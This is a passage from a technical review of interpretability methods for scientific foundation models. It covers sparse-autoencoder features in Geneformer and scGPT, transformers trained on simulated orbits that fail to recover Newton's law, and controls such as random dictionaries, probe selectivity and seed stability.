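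Even with the right background, an annotation would not be evidence of regulation, because genes in the same pathway are often co-expressed. Twenty genes picked from a plain table of correlations would often match a pathway too. Only 2,222 of the 336,067 matches that Kendiukhov counted for Geneformer were to a transcription factor's set of targets.

### How many concepts 82,525 features represent

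Kendiukhov trained a separate dictionary for each of Geneformer's 18 layers, with four units for each of the layer's 1,152 dimensions. More than 99 percent of the units were active at least once, so the number of active units mostly reflects the chosen dictionary size. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. But that count combines all 18 layers, each of which has its own 1,152 dimensions, so the ratio within a layer is only the 4 to 1 set in advance.

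A concept present in every layer could also be counted 18 times. Kendiukhov compared the directions of features and found that only 2 to 3 percent have a close match in the next layer, but two layers can store the same concept along different directions. In the three pairs of layers Kendiukhov examined, at least 97 percent of the earlier layer's features had a partner in the later layer that was active on the same genes much more often than expected.

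In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) show how much the number of active features depends on the autoencoder's size. They trained four autoencoders on scGPT's embeddings of the same immune cells. The smallest, with 1,000 units, had 811 active features, and the largest, with 10,000, had 6,923. Nearly half of the features examined had no interpretation from either an immunologist or a pathway test. This may be because the databases have gaps, as with Swiss-Prot, or because some features follow technical signals. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports both biological and technical signals in scGPT, Geneformer and a third model.

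Kendiukhov also defends the high count by arguing that 99.8 percent of the features are invisible to singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. The test compared each feature with a layer's 50 main directions, one at a time, and counted it as visible only if a cosine exceeded 0.7. A feature that mixes all 50 directions equally would fail this test because its cosine with each is only 0.14, even though together they reproduce it exactly. The result shows that almost none of the features closely match a single main direction, which is a much weaker claim than that they are invisible to linear methods.

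### Zeroing fifty features

To find out whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov set 50 richly annotated features in layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and ran the remaining layers. Each feature's score was the average change in the model's output for genes in its annotation, divided by the average change for all other genes. The median score was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2.

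The changed output shows that later layers use these features, but it is weaker evidence that they use them to represent a pathway, because each feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it is most active. Zeroing a feature directly changes only the embeddings of genes on which it was active, so those genes should be affected most regardless of what the databases contain. A stricter test would measure the effect on genes in the pathway on which the feature is never active.

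A high ratio can also be misleading, because positive and negative effects on other genes could cancel out and leave a tiny denominator. The largest ratio, 114.5, belongs to a feature whose removal changed the output by an average of −0.208 for annotated genes and +0.002 for the others. In Kendiukhov's list of the ten most specific features, the one with the largest average effect on annotated genes, −2.799, is related to cell division and has a ratio of only 7.6.

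scGPT did not show the effect at all. Its median ratio was 0.98, and none of its 50 features exceeded 2. Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' real expression levels and gave every gene a level of 1.0 instead, which probably weakened the result. The experiment would have to be repeated with real levels before anyone could compare the two models.

### Silencing one gene at a time

The gene-silencing data come from an experiment with CRISPR interference, which stops a chosen gene from being copied into RNA. Kendiukhov selected 100 silenced genes, 48 of which code for transcription factors in TRRUST, and ran 20 cells for each through Geneformer. Kendiukhov counted a layer-11 feature as responding if its activation in these cells differed clearly from its activation in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov used Fisher's test to check whether a responding feature's top genes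 included more of the factor's known targets than expected by chance.

Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6 percent) had a responding feature that matched their targets. Kendiukhov had set 30 percent as the criterion for success.

This outcome is compatible with the annotations and the ablations. One feature's top genes include MKI67, TOP2A and CDK1, which are more active in dividing cells. Such a feature will match a cell-division pathway, and zeroing it will disturb predictions for the genes on which it fires. It will also respond when researchers silence a transcription factor that cells need in order to divide. But it will respond in the same way to any other treatment that slows division, so the response does not identify the factor's targets. Kendiukhov therefore interprets the responses as signs of a shift in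 the state of the whole cell.

The test gave Geneformer the expression measured after silencing, so the model did not have to predict anything. Passing would therefore also have been ambiguous. If silencing gene T lowers the expression of genes A and B in the input, a feature that tracks A and B as a co-expressed group will respond, even if nothing in the model links them to T.

### Other reasons for the low score

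The test may have had little chance of succeeding. TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and on average only 2.54 features responded to each silenced gene. For example, if a factor has 200 real targets among 5,000 active genes and TRRUST lists 20 of them, a feature needs at least two of the listed targets among its top 20 genes to reach significance.

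If 30 percent of a feature's top genes are real targets, the feature has a 12 percent chance of containing two listed targets. A factor with two or three such features passes 23 to 32 percent of the time. If 15 percent are real targets, which is almost four times the background rate, the factor passes 7 to 10 percent of the time. The observed 6 percent is therefore evidence against features that closely match a factor's targets, but not against a weaker relationship.

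Kendiukhov considered whether the autoencoder had been trained on too few kinds of cell, since its data came only from K562. New autoencoders trained on an equal mix of K562 and immune, kidney and lung cells raised the score to 5 of 48. However, no factor passed with both sets of features, as five gained a match and three lost one. If those eight changes were random, a split at least that uneven would occur 73 percent of the time. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder.

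That conclusion goes too far, because the new autoencoders had the same design and were tested against the same incomplete reference. The K562 autoencoder for layer 11 reproduces about 82 percent of the variance in the embeddings. Training favours features that most reduce the reconstruction error, so a weak signal of regulation could be in the missing 18 percent or spread thinly over many features. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) examines this kind of limitation using simulated data, for which the true underlying variables are known. For Geneformer, a probe could be trained on the original embeddings to recognise known pairs of transcription factor and target gene, then tested on factors it had not seen. This would help to show whether the signal is absent from the embeddings or the autoencoders missed it.

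TRRUST could also be the wrong reference for K562 cells, since it combines evidence from many cell types and a transcription factor may not act on the same genes in K562. A follow-up, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), zeroed 120 features of Geneformer and recorded which features changed in later layers. It then paired the top genes of connected features to predict regulatory links. The predictions included 1.12 times as many TRRUST links as expected by chance, but 2.06 times as many links from experiments that map where transcription factors bind to DNA. Those experiments covered five cell lines, with more from K562 than from any other line.

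The choice of background may also explain the higher figure. Kendiukhov compared the predictions with all pairs of 184 factors and 22,076 genes, including genes silent in these cells. Transcription factors tend to bind near active genes, and the features' top genes are active by construction, so random pairs of active genes might also score well above 1.

### Later tests of regulation

Kendiukhov also used the gene-silencing data to test whether each target's expression moved in the predicted direction. In K562 it did for 52.08 percent of pairs. Chance agreement would be 52.06 percent, which is above 50 because most predictions and most measured changes are negative. For the 3,545 pairs with binding evidence, agreement was 0.89 percentage points above chance. Kendiukhov calls this a weak but detectable signal of direct regulation, but the standard error for that many pairs is about 0.83 points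 even if they are independent, so the excess could easily be noise.

Attention weights, which determine how much one gene's embedding draws on another's, give a more favourable result. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) used them to rank possible targets for nine transcription factors. In layer 13 of Geneformer, a known target ranked above another gene 65 percent of the time on average, and the ranking was better than chance for all nine factors. Geneformer may therefore contain some information about regulation that the SAE test missed. However, some of the signal comes from expression levels. In a related test on K562, correcting for general properties of the genes reduced the score for TRRUST links from 0.66 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

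The same study shows why silencing data are difficult to use as a reference. A gene's variance alone predicted which genes would respond to silencing with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for attention, and adding attention to three simple statistics about each gene did not improve the prediction. Changes in highly variable genes are easy to detect, whatever regulates those genes, while a direct target may barely respond if other regulators compensate. The preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), claimed in its full title that attention holds no unique regulatory signal. The journal version claims only that attention does not help to predict the effects of silencing.

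*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) avoided incomplete databases by using simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known regulatory network. The researchers trained scGPT from scratch on these cells, joined it to a model that predicts the effects of changing one gene, and scored how much each input gene contributed to each prediction. They compared the scores with the true network and with 999 rewired versions in which every gene kept its number of links.

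When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the whole network as the reference, the scores for input genes matched its direct links modestly but significantly better than they matched the links in rewired versions. The researchers then imitated someone who knows only which of the six most responsive genes are direct targets. The scores still did better with these targets than with randomly chosen ones, but no longer clearly better than with the rewired networks. They identified responsive genes, but not which of them the changed gene regulates directly. An incomplete reference can therefore hide a regulatory signal that a complete one reveals, and a comparison with random genes can suggest a signal that a comparison with rewired networks does not support. Kendiukhov's test of 48 transcription factors used an incomplete reference and no rewired networks, so it is open to both errors.

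## Planetary orbits and Newton's law of gravitation

Planetary motion has a reference without the gaps of a gene-regulation database. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The force pulls each body straight towards the other, and researchers can calculate it exactly for every planet they simulate.

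### Predicting an orbit without a force

Dividing the force on a planet by the planet's mass m₁ gives its acceleration, Gm₂/r², which depends only on the star's mass and the distance. Over a short time Δt, the next position then follows from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star.

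Johannes Kepler had found another way to predict orbits decades before Newton. A planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If a is half the ellipse's length and e measures how elongated it is, the planet's position relative to the Sun is

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) · sin E

The angle E comes from Kepler's equation, M = E − e · sin E, in which M grows at a constant rate of one turn per orbit. A model that has estimated the ellipse and the period from earlier points can continue the orbit indefinitely without using a mass or a force.

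A physicist can derive Newton's inverse-square law from Kepler's results. A planet that completes f circular orbits of radius r per year has an acceleration of 4π²f²r. Kepler found that f is proportional to r^(−3/2), so the acceleration is proportional to r⁻³ × r = r⁻². *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated orbits without physical labels, whose internal frequencies follow Kepler's relation with a fitted exponent of −1.4991. But getting from this relation to a force requires Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration, which the physicist has to supply.

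### Good orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network takes this step by itself. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The model learned to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. It receives positions as tokens, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU (1 AU is the average distance between Earth and the Sun). Observations are a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the other half.

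The transformer's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. This figure alone means little, because planets move only a short way between most observations. Repeating the previous position would reach about 0.998, based on the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. But one step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times lower than this rule's, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times lower.

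The simulation left out forces between planets and calculated each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation. Apart from rounding, every orbit in the training data is therefore a perfect ellipse. A model that continued ellipses perfectly could not have improved its predictions by also representing force.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict forces, which means that they continued training all its weights on the new task. In one experiment, they used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points. The predicted forces at the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that Gouvêa and colleagues applied to MEGNet's features, to express the model's predictions in terms of m₁,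 m₂ and r. They did this for five samples of 1,000 predictions:

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples are drawn at random from the same fine-tuned model's test predictions. If the model applied different laws to different solar systems, each sample would contain roughly the same mixture of them. The formulas probably differ because none of them fits well, so small differences between samples change which one fits best. The second formula is practically a constant. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth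 of the Sun's mass, so in solar masses cos(2.19m₁) is always almost exactly 1. The table shows that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but we can't determine from it what the model computes instead.

A control experiment confirmed that symbolic regression can find Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to an "oracle", a simple predictor that averages the labels of the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions returned the law for all five samples.

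But the oracle had an advantage because it received the planet's mass. That mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, so a light planet's orbit does not reveal it. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled forces from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their orbits determine both masses. The formula for this model's forces was m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

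### What the inductive-bias probe measures

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know how a model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe reads frozen embeddings. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a model's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others.

Their *inductive-bias probe* starts from a list of quantities that should matter, called the state. For a planet, these are the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. The researcher invents a task whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tunes the model on a few examples, and records its predictions for new inputs. The researcher then starts again from the original model with another invented task. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each. When the state can take only a limited number of values and the answers are yes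 or no, two probabilities summarise the results:

respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

Researchers need both measures because a model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Orbital states vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues compared how far apart the model's predictions were with how far apart an oracle's were. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

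If both the force and the shape of the ellipse are decodable from an embedding, the probe can use fine-tuning to show which of them, if either, the model uses when it learns something new. An ordinary probe can't show this. But a model can have the information and still score low on the fine-tuning probe. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to transformers for the board game Othello, in which the state is the position of the pieces. The trained model scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, no better than an untrained network, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet when they fine-tuned both to report which player had more pieces, the trained model was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent. Training had taught the model something useful about the board that the two scores did not reflect.

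They also found that the Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A model can predict the next move without telling such boards apart, just as it can predict a perfectly elliptical orbit without using the force.

### A network with mechanics built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already recovered Newton's law from a neural network. They used NASA data on the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and trained on 30 years of motion. Their graph network calculates the acceleration of body i as

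acceleration of i = (1/vᵢ) · Σ f(vᵢ, vⱼ, displacement from i to j), summed over all other bodies j

The function f is a small neural network, and each v is a number that training adjusts but that stays the same over time.

This equation already contains most of the mechanics. Dividing by vᵢ imposes Newton's second law and gives v the role of mass. The sum assumes that forces act between pairs and add up. Lemos and colleagues also made the force on j the exact opposite of the force on i, which is Newton's third law. The network receives only displacements, so it can't depend on where the solar system is. They also rotated the data randomly during training so that it wouldn't depend on the system's orientation. The training labels were accelerations, whereas Vafa's transformer received only positions. So f only had to learn how the force depends on the distance and the two masses.

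Symbolic regression on 500 outputs of f gave

F = −G · M₁M₂ · r⃗/r³

where r⃗ is the displacement, so the size of the force is GM₁M₂/r². The learned masses were wrong by 9.1 percent on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced f with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. It remained larger for bodies that barely affect the others, again because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration.

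In this network, the force between two bodies depends only on those two, unlike Allegro's pair energies, and the same function has to account for every pair at every moment. This leaves little room to divide the total force among the pairs incorrectly. Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because of such assumptions, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They did not remove the assumptions one at a time, so we don't know which were essential.

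The orbits their network predicted drifted away from the data after several months, and the formula extracted from the network was more accurate. Researchers can thus extract a law from a network even when its long-range predictions are mediocre.

### Changing how the transformer learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the transformer's failure and found a problem with its tokens. The model has to learn from the data which position bins are neighbours. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's position from its token embedding with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this poorly will struggle to calculate a distance, let alone 1/r².

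Rounding also hides the force in short stretches of an orbit. Over one week, the term acceleration × Δt² in the step formula is 0.0145 AU for Earth and about 0.0005 AU for Jupiter, while a bin is 0.0143 AU wide. With weekly observations, the last few tokens therefore contain almost no information about the force, and the model has to combine many earlier positions to predict well, which favours fitting a curve.

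Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training to make the model more robust to its own errors when it continued an orbit. They varied how many past positions the model received and used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the ellipse. With 100 positions, R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force, while with two positions the values were about 0.9 and 0.999.

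The simulation setup makes the second result less surprising. The star never moves and always has the same mass, so the planet's current position determines the force. A model given only two positions cannot simply extend a long stretch of the orbit, and it needs something equivalent to the acceleration to find the next point. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation of motion requires no more. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* calls the assumptions simple and general, but the choice of two positions relies on a specific fact about mechanics.

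The models given more positions predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who didn't know Newton's law and picked the model that predicted orbits most accurately would have picked one that represents the force less precisely.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and found a similar split. Their best forecaster has an added component that computes interactions between pairs of bodies. Adding this component cut the mean squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063 AU², but angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, drifted more than it did without it.

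Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test with 25 labelled forces per orbit. The plain transformer's predicted directions had an average cosine of 0.337 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how its embeddings change over time reached 0.544. Both figures are low for an easy task, since the force points from the planet to the star and its direction can be found by subtracting one position from the other, without any knowledge of gravity. Part of the failure in these tests must therefore come from how the models represent positions or learn from a few labels. The force comparison used a single training run of each model.

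### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning a model to test it can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of obtaining the force, using 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range. A linear probe on the frozen model had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. The neurons that changed most during fine-tuning tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely afterward.

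Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the mass of the Sun. This explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system but not the larger experiment behind the table of formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues report star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's.

The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence for Newton's law than it seems. Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on the same 50 test sets, and their comparison has no random-weight control. A more basic problem is that the step formula can be rearranged:

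acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt²

Over a short interval, a planet's acceleration is approximately a linear combination of its previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can therefore recover the acceleration from an embedding that encodes the first two positions and the model's prediction of the third. A model that only continues ellipses would pass this test too. A linear probe given those three positions would be a fairer baseline than one given the raw inputs.

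Internò and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to the probe's predictions and obtained 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on r and the star's mass. They describe this as recovering the inverse-square law, but their 1/r² term does not depend on the star's mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply 1/r², so doubling the star's mass doubles the force at every distance.

The two groups' results are compatible, because a probe can decode the force from a model that doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. Internò and colleagues give a good reason not to take failed fine-tuning as proof that the information is absent, but they do not show that the transformer uses the force to predict orbits. To test that, researchers could change the embedding along the probe's direction so that it encodes twice the force. If the model uses the force, the predicted path should bend towards the star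 by the amount the step formula gives for the doubled force.

### From gravity to chemistry

A model's accurate predictions don't show that it has learned a law if another description predicts the same data equally well. For a single planet and its star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law always predict the same orbit. Their predictions differ when planets pull noticeably on one another, since the orbits are then no longer exact ellipses. Vafa and colleagues left these forces out of their simulation, but the data that Lemos and colleagues used reflected them. To test whether a model has learned a law, researchers need data for which the law and simpler descriptions give different predictions.

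The same reasoning applies to chemistry, but the results are harder to interpret there. The researchers in this debate agree on the correct force and still disagree about what the transformer has learned. With chemical bonds, the reference is contested too, so a poor match has one more possible explanation. The oracle control would still help: chemists could give a simple predictor the bonding descriptors themselves and the same few labels that the network receives. If this predictor also failed, the network's failure would be weak evidence that it doesn't represent bonds.

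Built-in assumptions are harder to carry over. Lemos and colleagues could assume forces that depend on two bodies at a time, but in most materials the interaction between two atoms changes with their neighbours. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a network with the equations of mechanics built in to learn a force among three bodies at once. Symbolic regression returned the known formula, with a coefficient of 3.02 in one run and 3.01 in another, compared with the exact value of 3. That formula and Newton's are both short, but chemists have no reason to expect an equally short one for bond strength in an arbitrary crystal. A failed search there would therefore not show that a network had learned nothing about bonding.

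## Whether random features pass the same tests

In the orbit experiments, the oracle showed how well a simple predictor does when it has the right information. Researchers also need to test features that had no chance to learn the concept. Such features often score well, and most of the evidence comes from language models.

A researcher can randomise either the dictionary or the model. Randomising the dictionary while keeping the trained model shows what training the sparse autoencoder adds. Bau and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they rotated the units of an image network. To see what training the model adds, a researcher can randomise the model's weights and then train an autoencoder on it as usual, as Simon and Zou did when they shuffled ESM-2's weights.

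### A random dictionary for a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google with embeddings of 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary has 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time. The autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder stores the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues set one of these parts to random values and limited what training could change:

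- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions stay random, and training adjusts when the features are active.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a *frozen encoder*, each feature responds to a random combination of neurons, and training adjusts its threshold and its direction in the decoder.

They compared these versions with a fully trained autoencoder on reconstruction, probing and editing. Reconstruction is the share of the embeddings' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. For probing, they picked the single feature most related to a concept, such as the language of a text, and trained a classifier on it. Guessing scores 0.5. For editing, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing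 other facts about Paris, such as the language its people speak. The editing score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

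In a test of interpretability, a language model described 200 features and then used the descriptions to predict which texts activate them. It was right 90 percent of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 percent for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. But their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does equally well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version was trained only three times, so the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

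The editing scores also look better than they are, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. It fails to move Paris but preserves every other fact. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for doing nothing. In the other two layers, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish good features from random ones there.

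The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because its directions can still align partly with a concept. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times the random starting vector and 0.6 times a concept's direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The frozen encoder is the best comparison for the concept matches in scientific models, because F1 depends on when a feature is active. In the table, the frozen encoder's features achieve 62 percent of the fully trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing.

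Random features can score this well because there are so many to choose from. Suppose a concept shifts the embedding along one direction by ten times the usual spread, and the spread is the same in every direction. A probe that finds this direction makes almost no mistakes. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Along that random direction, the shift is 0.9 times the spread, and a cut-off halfway between the two groups classifies about 67 percent of a balanced test set correctly. A score like this shows that the model's embeddings contain the concept, but not that the autoencoder isolated it.

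Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Each type reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder trained on a chemistry model could therefore miss nitrates, which occur in one PubChem molecule in a thousand, even if the model represents them.

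### A trained dictionary for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to recognise which words activate them. Its scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a check, Heap and colleagues replaced the word embeddings in a trained model with a new random vector every time a word appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that features can fail this test.

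One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose that the input x combines a few active ingredients z, so that x = Dz. A random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are different, but the same few components are active, and an autoencoder can recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

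The description scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and random models. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not rule out that autoencoders find something learned in trained models.

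How well an untrained model does depends on the concept. Simon and Zou's shuffled ESM-2 matched no Swiss-Prot concepts, but density was easy to decode from untrained interatomic potentials. Carbonyl groups could also be easy, because most of them are written in SMILES with the same few characters. An untrained chemical language model that only mixes neighbouring tokens might produce a good carbonyl feature.

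### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the *control task*, they gave every distinct word an arbitrary part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined

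selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network scored only 0.1 point higher on the real task, which does not make up for its much greater ability to memorise.

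Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Individual words are probably easier to recognise in the first layer. The same could happen in a crystal model, where the elements are easy to recognise in early layers.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word has the same arbitrary label in training and testing, so memorising the label helps a probe. Stepurko and Laulainen's shuffled labels are a different control, because nothing their probes memorised in training could help on the test crystals.

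For molecules, the arbitrary labels should be assigned to whatever the probe might memorise. Suppose a neural-network probe predicts whether oxygen atoms belong to carbonyl groups and is right for 950 of 1,000. The researcher then assigns an arbitrary yes or no to each distinct five-token stretch of SMILES around an oxygen and retrains the probe on these labels, and it is right for 900. Its selectivity is 95 − 90 = 5 points. If a linear probe gets 930 right on the real task and 650 on the control task, its selectivity is 28 points, and it provides better evidence despite its lower accuracy.

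*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a stricter control for probes that might rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. A chemist could likewise shuffle carbonyl labels among oxygen atoms that follow an = sign. A probe that clearly beats this control must distinguish carbonyls from other groups with a double-bonded oxygen.

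For continuous properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with

1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

Its control shuffles the target values, as Stepurko and Laulainen's did. To test memorisation in crystals, researchers could instead give each element an arbitrary value and have the probe predict the average of these values over each formula.

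Low selectivity does not prove that a property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48 percent on arbitrary parts of speech. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but another experiment suggested the opposite. The control task assumes that the embedding contains no information about the arbitrary labels, but any labelling of words is easy to learn from an embedding that identifies each word precisely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats high selectivity as evidence that the model encodes the property and low selectivity as inconclusive.

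### Other seeds and other sizes

If a feature belongs to the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same embeddings should find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the *seed*, the number that sets their random starting values. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M and 30 percent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Some unshared features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

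Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 percent. The two studies used different models and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but descriptions of the features could still score well. Measuring stability therefore helped distinguish the untrained model from the trained one, which scoring descriptions alone might not have done.

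The unstable features captured some real structure. Suppose 20 true features lie in one plane of the embedding space. An autoencoder can reconstruct them from various sets of directions in that plane, and runs with different seeds will learn different sets. In an artificial dataset of this kind, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features sharing a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while features without a shared plane almost always did. In GPT-2 as well, the unstable features from one run together covered much the same space as those from another.

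Stable features also mattered more. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

Sparse autoencoders can score well on standard metrics long before their features stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the larger run on reconstruction and single-feature probing, but only 2 percent of the features strictly matched, compared with 29 percent at 50 million tokens. Cohen and colleagues trained on 5 million molecules with one embedding each. Their dictionary is smaller, so these percentages don't apply to it, but its good scores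 do not guarantee that another run would find the same carbonyl feature.

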